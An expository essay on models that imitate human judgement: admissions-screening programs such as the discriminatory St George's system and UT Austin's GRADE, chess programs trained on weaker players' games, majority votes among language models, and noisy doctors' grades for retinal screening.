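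Equal weights must do better than the average random formula, for the same reason that a panel does better than its average member. The calculation for a panel of psychologists in Goldberg's study also applies to the random formulas. No two formulas can correlate by more than 1, so their sum is at least as accurate as they are on average. The random formulas give every piece of evidence the same weight on average, so adding them all up produces the equal-weights formula.

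Equal weights are not guaranteed to beat a regression on outcomes, and for the psychiatric diagnoses their correlation with the outcome was .12 lower. Regression weights are unstable when data are scarce, and Dawes estimates that they begin to beat equal weights at 15 or 20 cases per variable. The Oregon regression was borderline because it was fitted to half of the students, or about 18 per variable. Goldberg's sample of 861 patients provided many more cases per variable.

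The random formulas still relied on some expertise, because somebody had chosen the variables and decided which direction was good. Dawes thought experts do this well. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors recorded features of the tissue and then rated the overall severity of each case. A regression on the recorded features predicted how long the patients lived, but the overall ratings had virtually no relation to survival, so a model trained to reproduce those ratings would have learned the doctors' least useful output.

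Dawes knew of only one published failure of bootstrapping. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 companies would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios and found that most of the models then beat the officers they were based on. But a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the companies correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

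For an admissions office, these results weaken the case for training a model on past decisions. Where everyone agrees on which qualities matter and in which direction, the office can list them and add up applicants' scores on them. This gives it the same consistency without the selectors' mistakes in weighting. It does not correct mistakes in choosing the qualities or their direction. A model of the selectors' decisions will also count anything that they wrongly count.

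*A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer's 1971 talk to a conference on medical education, recommended that medical schools model their own admissions decisions anyway. Rorer argued that if the decisions had any validity, equations derived from them would almost certainly have more. Schools that would not let an equation decide could at least use it for screening. Dawes had found a score below which his committee never admitted anyone, and suggested rejecting such applicants without discussion, which would leave the decisions unchanged. Assuming ten minutes per case, he estimated that this would save American graduate schools $18 million a year.

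Rorer also thought an equation would make admissions easier to reform. It makes the policy explicit, so people can question it, and changing a number is easier than changing a committee's habits.

### The screening program at St George's

By the end of that decade, a medical school in London had built something close to what Rorer proposed. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, helped screen its 2,000 or more applications a year. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written applications alone and offered places to some 70% of those it interviewed, so most applicants' chances depended on the screening. Franglen wanted to reduce the work, and he hoped that a computer would treat all applicants alike, because human selectors were inconsistent.

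*A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), describes how the program came about. Franglen analysed how the staff made their choices, wrote rules that imitated them, and adjusted the rules until the scores matched the selection panel's grades. In 1979 the panel and the program both assessed that year's applicants, with a 90–95% match. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial screening.

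Lowry and Macpherson call the 90–95% figure a correlation, while IEEE Spectrum treats it as the share of cases in which program and panel agreed. If it is a share of cases, it is less impressive than it looks, because when selectors turn down three applicants in four, a program that rejects everybody agrees with them 75% of the time.

The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth, and classified everyone as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Whatever their academic record, applicants with non-European names lost 15 points, and women lost three on average.

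In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator who worked with the program, told his manager that it discriminated, and the manager told him to keep this confidential in case Dr Collier heard of it. When an internal review noticed that the program used names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

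Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, had written to the dean four times to ask how the school chose its students and had received one reply. In November 1986 he happened to walk past an open door and saw Evans entering an application. At Collier's request, Evans entered the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. When he changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score became 37. Lower scores were better, and only the first would have earned the applicant an interview. The 18-point gap is the sum of the two penalties. Franglen then came into the room and answered "It used to be worse" when Collier told him that the program was illegal.

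Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality the next day. They had recently published an article accusing other London medical schools of discrimination. In 1988 the commission found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview solely because of their race or sex. The commission had the power to serve the school with a formal notice but decided not to. It criticised the many staff who did not know what was in the program and those who knew but did not report it. It recommended that no one person have sole responsibility for any stage of selection. St George's offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

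### What the program revealed about the selectors

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias and only reproduced what the selectors were already doing. Franglen had removed the inconsistency between selectors but not the prejudice they shared, which is consistent with Cronbach and Gleser's warning about common misconceptions. The 1979 test could not have exposed this prejudice, because it counted agreement as success even when the program and the panel both rejected a good applicant for her name. A fair program would have scored worse because it would have disagreed with the panel in those cases.

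The 60 applicants also show how a serious fault can look small in an overall figure. They made up 3% of all applicants, which is perhaps why Franglen called the effect marginal. They must have been a much larger share of the applicants who were women or had non-European names. Nobody could work out the share by race because the form did not record race, so the commission recommended adding the question.

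The 15 points are an exact record of what the school did to applicants once the program had taken over the screening. They are also good evidence that the selectors had marked people down before then, but weaker evidence of how much. In a reply to a reader of his blog, Collier remarks that what set St George's apart was that the part played by racist staff "was quantified". The flat maximum is a reason for caution about that claim. Quite different weights can produce almost the same ranking, so a close match with the panel does not prove that the panel's own penalty was 15 points rather than 8 or 20. Dawes himself drew this conclusion in 1972, calling linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit the data too easily.

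The program may also have changed individual applicants' chances. When people read the forms, an applicant with a non-European name might have been assessed by a selector who didn't share the prejudice. The program removed that possibility by applying the same penalty to every such applicant, although Franglen had hoped consistency would make the process fairer.

Writing the rule down made the discrimination provable. According to IEEE Spectrum, such discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and St George's was caught because the commission could point to it in a computer program. The school had a better record than most of its neighbours. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

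Without a written rule, researchers have to infer discrimination from patterns of acceptance. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) examined whether ethnic minorities were at a disadvantage, and how it arose, by following 6,901 applicants to Britain's 28 medical schools. Even when such data show a clear difference, its cause can be disputed. The Independent later quoted a statement that called racial discrimination a "possible, but not proven" explanation, while the schools pointed to the training of selectors and to candidates' interview performance. Collier had a written rule to test, so he needed only one application form and a few minutes to change two entries, leaving the rest alone, and see whether the score changed.

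Rorer was therefore right that an explicit policy can be questioned, but St George's used its policy in full for four years before anyone questioned it effectively. Those who saw the rule were mostly junior, or had already accepted it, and Collier says the dean told him that he would not understand the program.

### GRADE at the University of Texas

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin had a similar workload problem. In the early 1990s it received about 200 PhD applications a year, and at least two members of staff read each one. By 2013 it received almost three times as many. In response, Waters and Miikkulainen built the Graduate Admissions Evaluator, which they describe in *GRADE* (2013). They trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labelled with whether the committee had admitted the applicant.

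GRADE is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no answers. It turns a weighted sum s of an applicant's features into a probability of admission, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training chooses weights that make the past decisions probable, while penalising each weight in proportion to its size. Features that add little to the others therefore get a weight of zero, which left 58 of the 427 features in the model. These included undergraduate grades, GRE scores, research area and patterns of words in recommendation letters. Words such as "best" and "research" were associated with admission, and "good" and "programming" with rejection.

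One of the most heavily weighted features was the applicant's last university, which GRADE represented by how often the committee had admitted people from there. A university with few or no past applicants got a value close to the average for rarely seen universities. GRADE had no information about publications, prizes or the standing of the letter writers.

GRADE scored all 588 applicants in 2013 and sorted them into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections, but unlike the program at St George's, it did not reject anyone by itself. Committee members had to read the applications in the middle group in full. They quickly checked the others for information that was not available to the model, and did a full review only if they disagreed with the score.

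In 2011 the department needed 1,125 reviews for 545 applicants, or 2.06 each. In 2013 it needed 362 full reviews for 588 applicants, or 0.62 each, which Waters and Miikkulainen report as a 71% reduction per applicant. They estimate that the staff spent 145 hours, 74% less than the 549 hours under the old process.

These figures somewhat overstate the saving. They leave out 150 full reviews that committee members carried out even though the chair had told them the reviews were unnecessary. With these included, reviews per applicant fell by about 58%. The figure of 549 hours also relies on an estimate that each review took a third longer without GRADE's help. If one counts the extra reviews and allows 20 minutes for every full review in both years, the time saved is still a little over half.

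GRADE's predictions matched the committee's decisions for 87.1% of applicants in 2013. The committee rejected 84.4% of applicants, so a system that rejected everyone would have matched 84.4% of its decisions. Waters and Miikkulainen make this point themselves and call the accuracy figure "not very meaningful" on its own. GRADE matched about 16 more decisions out of 588 than blanket rejection would have. It was more useful for ranking files, since it could identify, with almost no mistakes, roughly half of the applicants whom the committee would reject.

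Reviewers saw GRADE's score before they gave their own, so even this agreement was not independent. When a reviewer checked a file and did not object, the evaluation recorded the reviewer's score as identical to GRADE's. By this measure, GRADE came within 0.2 points of the human score, on a scale from 0 to 5, for 40% of files. Two human reviewers came that close to each other for 50.3%. In a 2012 trial, the committee worked without seeing GRADE's output, but the published accuracy figures are from 2013.

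The reviewers disagreed with each other, so there was noise to remove, and a model of the whole committee might well have judged applicants better than a single reader did, but nobody tested this. Inside Higher Ed (2020) reports that GRADE's creators presented it as a system for replicating the committee's decisions and did not claim it would improve them.

Waters and Miikkulainen checked for bias by giving the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. The model assigned all three a weight of zero, and they concluded that the department admitted people on academic merit. The zero weights are weaker evidence than they appear, because the penalty in the training procedure removes any feature that adds little to the others, and critics of GRADE pointed out that other features can carry the same information. If the committee had undervalued graduates of women's colleges, the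 feature for the applicant's university would already contain much of the effect, and gender would add little. Collier's test would have found nothing either, since switching an applicant's gender cannot change the score when the model gives gender no weight. Comparing scores and decisions across groups of equally qualified applicants would have been more informative. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, told Inside Higher Ed that he was surprised to find no sign of any such audit.

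The department used GRADE for the academic years 2013 to 2019 and stopped in early 2020. On 1 December 2020, while GRADE's creators were presenting it to physicists at the University of Maryland, the department announced on Twitter that it had phased the system out because it was aware of "the potential to encode bias". The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) connects the announcement with a widely shared criticism that Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, had posted the day before. The university later said, in a statement Texas Standard printed in full, that changes in data and software had made GRADE hard to maintain. It did not give bias as the reason. The department had stopped using GRADE months before the public criticism, and no published evidence shows which reason mattered more in that decision.

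Steve Rolston, the chair of physics at Maryland, raised the more basic objection that admissions have no obvious correct answer to check a program against. If a program sorts photographs of dogs, he told Inside Higher Ed, one can check afterwards that they are dogs. He also doubted that a human check was much of a safeguard, because a reader who knows that the algorithm rated a file poorly will read it differently. Decisions made after 2013 partly reflect GRADE's scores for this reason, so a model trained on them would partly be learning from those scores.

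### What each office could find out

| | Oregon | St George's | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model imitated | The committee's ratings | The panel's grades | The committee's decisions to admit or reject |
| What its makers compared it with | Teachers' ratings after two to five years | The panel's grades in 1979 | The committee's decisions in 2013 |
| Main result | Correlation of .25, against .19 for the committee | 90–95% match | 87.1% agreement, against 84.4% for rejecting everyone |
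| What this could establish | Whether the model judged admitted students better than the committee had | Whether the program could stand in for the panel | Whether GRADE could predict the committee and save it time |

Only the Oregon comparison could have shown the selectors doing worse than an alternative. It found that equal weights did better than both the selectors and the model, although with 23 students the evidence is thin. At St George's and in Texas, the selectors' decisions were correct by definition, so every departure from them counted as the model's error. Both schools could therefore establish that they had a cheaper way to make similar decisions, but not whether those decisions were good.

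Rolston's objection does not fully excuse this. A medical school knows which of its students pass their examinations, and a PhD programme knows who finishes. Either could have compared those results with the scores it gave the same people as applicants, as Dawes did with far fewer resources. The comparison would have covered only admitted students, and it would not have been enough at St George's. The people the penalties harmed most never became students there, so the school had no examination results for them.

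## Chess programs trained on weak players' games

Chess is a much better test of a model of judgement than university admissions, because deciding who won doesn't require an expert's opinion. Online players earn ratings from their results, and programs can earn them in a similar way.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether a model that only imitates people can outperform every person it learned from. Starting from about a billion games on the website Lichess, they trained three versions of a program called ChessFormer, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. ChessFormer is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and was trained only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

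When choosing moves with almost no randomness, the 1000 version reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500 and the 1300 version about 1500, each higher than any of the players whose games it was trained on. On the usual rating formula, the 1000 version's lead of 450 to 500 points over the strongest of those players means scoring about 93 to 95 points in 100 games, with a draw counting as half a point. The 1500 version did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on.

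These ratings are indirect. Each version played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess engine, at three of its weaker settings. The researchers had rated those settings by having Stockfish play other programs on Lichess. ChessFormer did not play any 1000-rated people, so it is more certain that the lead exists than exactly how large it is.

### A majority vote in every position

A network that predicts moves gives each possible move a probability. With enough data, the probability that minimises training error for each move is the share of players who would choose it in that position. If the program then picks a move at random according to these probabilities, it chooses each move, including the mistakes, as often as those players would.

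A setting called temperature, written τ, adjusts the probabilities before the program picks a move at random. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. At τ = 1 nothing changes. Lower values favour moves that were already likely, and near zero the program always plays the most likely move. This is like having the players vote on the position and playing the move with the most votes, even if it gets less than half of them.

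In this invented example, 40% of players find the best move in a position. The other 60% either split among six different errors, with 10% making each, or all make the same error. The table shows how often the program plays the best move in each case.

| Temperature | Errors scattered over six moves | Everyone who errs falls for one trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 51% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
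| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

In the first case, the low-temperature program does better than the strongest player in the crowd if that player finds the best move in half of such positions. In the second case, it does worse than any player who ever avoids the trap. The vote selects the best move in the first case even though most players miss it, which Condorcet's jury theorem does not cover.

In 100 games between the 1000 version and Stockfish, Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but it rose by more than 5 in some positions, and avoiding a few blunders can decide a game. In one position, Black's queen can capture a bishop or a rook, but either capture loses the queen on the next turn. As the temperature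 falls, the program settles on taking a pawn with check instead.

### The conditions of the theorem

The proofs in *Transcendence* assume that all experts face the same mix of cases, that each training label comes from a randomly chosen expert, and that the network has unlimited data and can fit any pattern. Under these assumptions, a program that samples at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best expert, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. At a low enough temperature, it beats the best expert if and only if the experts' most common answer to each case scores higher on average than the best expert does.

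Zhang and colleagues prove that this condition holds in two situations. In one, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks an answer at random. In the other, several experts are each flawless on one kind of case and guess at random on the rest, and the test includes at least two of these kinds.

Both proofs assume that errors come from random guessing, which spreads them evenly over all the possible answers. Correlated errors can make one wrong answer the most common. If this happens often enough, the condition fails, and lowering the temperature makes the program worse. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

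### Why the 1500 version did not improve

They attribute the 1500 version's result to less diverse training games. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips.

To test this, they measured how widely players' moves spread in positions that occurred often. Their measure is the entropy of the moves divided by its highest possible value,

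−Σ p log₂ p / log₂ N,

where p is the share of players who choose a move and N is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players spread evenly over all legal moves. With 30 legal moves, the scattered errors in the invented example give about 0.51 and the trap gives about 0.20. As the explanation predicts, the average was highest for games with the 1000 cap and lowest for games with the 1500 cap.

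This is weaker support than it looks, because entropy also falls when players agree on a good move. A low value therefore does not show that they make the same mistakes. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique.

Another possible explanation is that a network this small, playing blind, cannot get much beyond 1500, but *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this. The team further trained copies of the three ChessFormers on grandmasters' games, and did the same with a network of the same size that had learned from Lichess games without a rating cap. Results improved a little with each higher cap and much more with the uncapped network. Size alone therefore probably did not limit the 1500 version, although the uncapped network came from a different project and may have differed in other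 ways.

### Traps that most weak players fall for

Maia is a family of nine chess programs, each trained on the games of Lichess players at one level between 1100 and 1900. Each program plays the move it rates most likely (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020), which is the same as using a temperature of zero. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that every version plays above the level of the players it was trained on. They compare the 1100 version to a "committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes average out. Errors that players share, however, are easy to find in real games.

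But Maia still makes human blunders. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that move more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues also show a position where, by Maia's predictions, players keep making a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of around 1500, so a vote among players rated below that would choose the wrong move.

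*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a million such positions using Maia-2, a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. In each position, Maia-2's top choice is a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at high ratings. The researchers searched for these positions, so the number does not show what share of all positions are traps.

They then retrained only the network's last layer, separately for each chess theme, using the best moves as labels. On new positions, the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The correction had to come from outside the weak players' decisions, as it did when Epping and colleagues corrected a crowd's cancer ratings. It also depended on the rest of the network, which had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so the result does not show that a program trained only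 on beginners' games could be corrected in the same way.

Programs that imitate strong players can play worse than those players. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program called Allie on 91 million human games and tested several versions in 7,483 games against people. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie performed at 2136 when it sampled its moves at that level and 2260 when it always played the most likely one. Removing randomness helped, but the program remained 240 points below the players it was imitating. Strong players work out what will happen several moves ahead, and Allie could not reproduce this in one step. As in the house-price example, the error can be split into misfit and noise, and here the model's misfit (m²) was larger than the noise it removed.

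Allie matched these opponents, with a performance rating of 2528, only when it could look ahead. It compared future positions using its own forecast of who would win, which it had learned from the results of the games. That forecast is an outcome model, so the strongest version of Allie combined a model of judgement with information about results.

Training on stronger players' games may add little on its own at this level. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a network on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800, and it reached 1837 on Stockfish's scale. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised its rating to 1890. The players' ratings are on Lichess's scale, which differs from Stockfish's, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the network surpassed the players it learned from.

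### Votes among language models

Several studies from late 2026 test majority votes and averages outside chess, using answers from language models instead of people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Averaging 30 unbiased, independent answers would have removed most of the error, but the median gain was only about 2% of that reduction. Answers to the same question scattered independently around a wrong value, so their average stayed close to that value. In the notation of the house-price example, B² was much larger than σ².

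*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports almost the same problem in a multiple-choice test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This comparison favours the single model, because identifying the best one requires an answer key, and the vote may still have beaten a typical model.

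Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 answers from a model to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time, so no way of choosing among them could have corrected the other errors. Asking the same model to reason again rarely changed the result. Having it write programs and running them helped more. When the vote was overruled only if at least six of eight programs agreed, this corrected about 2.6 answers per 100 and turned no right answers into wrong ones.

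### Three ways to surpass the teachers

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three routes to transcendence. One is removing noise, which they call skill denoising. For this route, they assume that all experts see the same mix of cases, that the test cases resemble the training cases, and that the experts' errors are uncorrelated. Their experiment with 100 invented experts met all these assumptions.

The second route, skill selection, drops the assumption that everyone sees the same cases and relies on experts mostly answering questions in their own field, as lawyers do with law. For two experts a and b, let r be how well each answers a question and g the share of the training answers to it that each supplies. If the model samples its answers at a temperature of 1, it can beat both experts only if

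(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)

is positive on average. In other words, the expert who answers a question better must usually also supply more of the answers to it.

To test this, Abreu and colleagues divided their fictional facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of areas covering 1% or 10% of all the facts. They varied how strictly experts kept to what they knew. At the loosest setting, experts wrote down a fifth of the facts they came across in areas they knew nothing about. The stricter the experts were, the more accurate the model became, and with enough experts it was almost always right.

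Frisoni and colleagues built selection into a chess program. They trained separate networks on individual grandmasters' games and added a component that chooses two of the networks at each step of the calculation. The program beat averaging the networks by up to 3 points per 100 games, and also beat the same design trained on games divided at random. But it scored only about 69 points per 100 games against Stockfish's weakest setting, so it surpassed the other networks but not the grandmasters.

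In skill generalisation, the third route, the model combines facts that different experts know, such as the town where a composer was born and the river that runs through it. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts from experts who made no errors, and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. The model then answered 34% of the two-step questions that no single expert could answer, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because it could then look up two separate facts, each of which some expert knew.

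When a model replaces experts who all judge the same kind of case, normally only skill denoising applies. If every radiologist in a hospital labels the same scans, or receives scans at random, each supplies an equal share of the labels, so g_a − g_b is zero and so is the whole expression for skill selection. Generalisation can add little, because new scans resemble the old ones and a radiologist does not usually need a fact that only a colleague knows. The hospital could still gain from selection if it sent difficult scans to the specialists who read them best, because the labels for those scans would then come mostly from the specialists.

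## Eye doctors' grades and automated retinal screening

Grading photographs of the retina is a task of this kind, because many doctors judge the same sort of image. Screening programmes already use models of judgement for it. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness, but early treatment prevents most of the vision loss. Programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and a grader places each photograph on a five-step scale: no disease, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (when new vessels grow). Patients graded moderate or worse should see a specialist, so doctors call these grades "referable".

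The grade can depend on very small details. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall, looks much like a small haemorrhage. If the photograph shows nothing else, a microaneurysm means mild disease and a haemorrhage means moderate disease.

Google collected a large set of such grades to train its models. In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues report that two experts gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time. An expert who graded the same image again later gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time, so much of the disagreement would remain even if one doctor graded everything. The disagreements also affected treatment. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2019), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues found that for more than 20% of the images in a similar dataset, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a referral.

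### Digits with the wrong labels

Guan and colleagues wanted networks that were much better than the doctors who labelled the training images. To show that this was possible, they started with MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, for which they knew every correct answer. Before training, they changed some of the training labels to a different digit, chosen at random. They tested the trained network on new digits with correct labels.

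The last row of the table is a calculation, not a test result. It assumes that someone labels every 7 as a 1 and makes no other mistakes.

| Training labels | Share of labels that are wrong | Errors on new digits |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0% | 1.01% |
| Half changed at random | 50% | 2.29% |
| Four in five changed at random | 80% | 8.23% |
| Every 7 labelled 1 | about 10% | about 11% |

When four in five labels are wrong, the wrong labels for any digit are spread over the nine other digits, so each of those gets about 9% of the labels. The correct digit gets 20% and still wins the vote, as the best move did in the chess example with scattered errors.

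If every 7 is labeled 1, the labels don't distinguish the two digits, so the network learns to call both 1 and gets all the 7s wrong. These labels are 90% correct, yet they would produce a slightly worse network than labels that are 20% correct.

More data can make up for random errors. Guan and colleagues estimated how much using mutual information, which measures how far a label reduces uncertainty about the truth. If a label for one of ten digits is right with probability p, and the errors are spread evenly, it carries

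ln 10 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/9)

units of information. A label that is always right carries 2.3 units, and one that is right 20% of the time carries 0.044. By this measure, 60,000 of the bad labels should be worth about 1,150 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

Guan and colleagues concluded that a network can surpass its teacher "provided the teacher's errors are random". The errors in their experiment were random because they changed the digits' labels without regard to what the digits looked like. Doctors' errors, however, do depend on the image. Raghu and colleagues show two photographs that specialists graded as free of disease after discussion. Individual doctors had all given one the same grade, but their grades for the other varied widely.

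### A network with a separate output for each doctor

Guan and colleagues had 126,522 retinal photographs for training, with grades from 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees, each of whom had seen only some of the images. The usual approach was to average the grades for each image and train a network to predict the average, which discards the record of who gave which grade.

They instead gave the network 31 outputs. Thirty of them each predicted the grades of one doctor who had graded at least 1,000 images, and the last predicted the grades of all the remaining doctors together. The outputs shared the rest of the network, so every doctor's grades helped train that shared part. For a new image, the network averaged the 31 predictions.

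In a second stage, the researchers replaced the plain average with a weighted one. For each training image, they combined the predictions for the doctors who had not graded it and adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the grades the image had received. The predictions for a doctor gained weight if they helped to predict colleagues' grades, particularly if the errors in them differed from those in the predictions for other doctors.

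The test used 3,547 photographs that three retina specialists had graded and discussed until they agreed. Guan and colleagues removed these specialists' grades from the training data, so the network was tested against better-qualified graders it had not learned from. The network trained on average grades chose the wrong step of the scale for 23.83% of the images. The error fell to 21.86% with separate outputs and to 20.58% with weights, which is about 115 fewer wrong grades than with average grades. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not reduce the error further. On the simpler question of whether a patient needed a referral, the error fell from 9.92% to 9.07%.

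These comparisons are between networks, so they do not show how far any of them surpassed the doctors. The weights also can't correct an error that most of the doctors share. If nearly all of them overlook the same kind of faint lesion, the output for a doctor who sees it will predict the others' grades less well, so its weight may fall even though that doctor is right.

### Rating the raters without an answer key

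Statisticians had worked out much earlier how to estimate each rater's reliability when nobody knows the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with errors in patient records. Different doctors may record different answers when they take the same patient's history. The method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters:

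1. Give each case provisional probabilities, usually the share of raters who chose each answer.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct. For each rater, work out how often they give each answer to cases of each true kind. Also work out how common each kind of case is.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probabilities for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that a case is of kind k is proportional to

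π(k) × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × … × θₙ(k).

Here π(k) is the share of cases of kind k, and θⱼ(k) is how often rater j gives their observed answer on cases of that kind.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that is easy to recast as eye screening. Suppose 20% of patients have referable disease. Grader A flags 75% of the diseased patients and 40% of the healthy ones, B flags 65% and 30%, and C, who is more reliable, flags 90% and 20%. A and B say a particular patient has the disease, and C says the patient does not.

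For "diseased" the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or about 0.010. For "healthy" it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.077. The patient therefore has an 11% chance of being diseased, although the majority voted for disease. A and B raise so many false alarms that their votes only lift the probability from 20% to about 50%, and C's vote then lowers it to 11%.

The method can also use grades from biased graders. A grader who consistently grades one step too low is as informative as an accurate one, once the error table shows the pattern. But the table can show it only if most of the other graders do not share this bias.

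*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states the key assumption that raters' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed. If every grader instead overlooks the same faint lesions, step 1 gives those images a 100% probability of being healthy. Step 2 then credits every grader with a correct answer, step 3 returns the same probabilities, and the calculation stops, having overestimated every grader's reliability. Passonneau and Carpenter write that "two wrongs make a right" when researchers measure quality by agreement.

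Allowing some cases to be harder than others does not solve this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that estimates each case's difficulty as well as each rater's ability. It infers the difficulty from the same answers, so an image that everyone misreads in the same way looks easy. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with several AI judges, at least allows for shared mistakes. As judgements come in, it updates both the probability that the label is correct and the probability that the judges share a bias.

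Raghu and colleagues state that the independence assumption does not hold for retinal grades. A method of this kind also achieved little on Google's images. Guan and colleagues used a later version to clean up the labels, then trained their original network on the result. This reduced the five-step error by only 0.09 percentage points, compared with 1.97 for separate outputs. One likely reason is that most images had only a few grades, which gave the method little to compare.

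### What discussion found that voting missed

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, examined how much the choice of reference standard matters. Three retina specialists independently graded a set of photographs, 1,813 of which were clear enough to grade. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on at all, partly in writing and partly in person, until they agreed on a grade. The study used these adjudicated grades as the reference standard.

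By that standard, 210 images showed referable disease. Sensitivity is the share of these cases that a grader catches. Before the discussion, it was 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% for the individual specialists and 88.1% for their majority vote. The vote had graded 22 of the remaining 25 images (11.9%) as free of disease and three as mild, and these were identified as referable only in discussion.

Condorcet's theorem predicts that the majority vote of three fully independent graders with the same sensitivities would be wrong on about 28 of the 210 images. The specialists' vote missed 25, which is close to that prediction, so the misses alone do not prove that the specialists shared an error.

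The mild cases are better evidence. Of 125 images that turned out to show mild disease, the majority had graded 62 correctly and called 58 healthy. When a majority is right only half the time, adding similar graders is unlikely to help much. The corrections were also mostly upward, since discussion raised the grade of 97 images and lowered it for 16. Krause and colleagues then combined the specialists' votes with those of three general ophthalmologists. The panel of six missed 32 referable cases, more than the three specialists had missed alone, though six votes can tie, and the count depends on how ties are settled.

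A vote counts only each grader's conclusion, but in a discussion one grader can point to a microaneurysm, visible as a red dot, that the other two overlooked. When a specialist reviewed 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority had differed from the adjudicated grade, missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of the differences. Another 20% came from artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like a lesion. The same spot appeared on many photographs from one camera, so graders could repeat the mistake.

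The discussions also changed the task. The official definitions left some cases open, such as whether an eye with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe, and the specialists agreed on more precise definitions as they went along. Some of what the study counts as error before the discussions therefore came from people drawing the line between grades in different places. All three specialists said afterwards that they had worked more precisely than doctors usually do in practice.

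An adjudicated grade is still an opinion about a photograph. Krause and colleagues scored three specialists' first grades against adjudicated grades from the same three people, which probably makes the specialists look more accurate in comparison with the ophthalmologists. A confident specialist can also talk the others into a mistake during discussion. The next step is to train on what later happened to patients.

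### How a majority label can hide an improvement

A model judged against the majority's grades would score lower for finding the 25 cases that the vote missed, just as a fair program would have scored lower at St George's.

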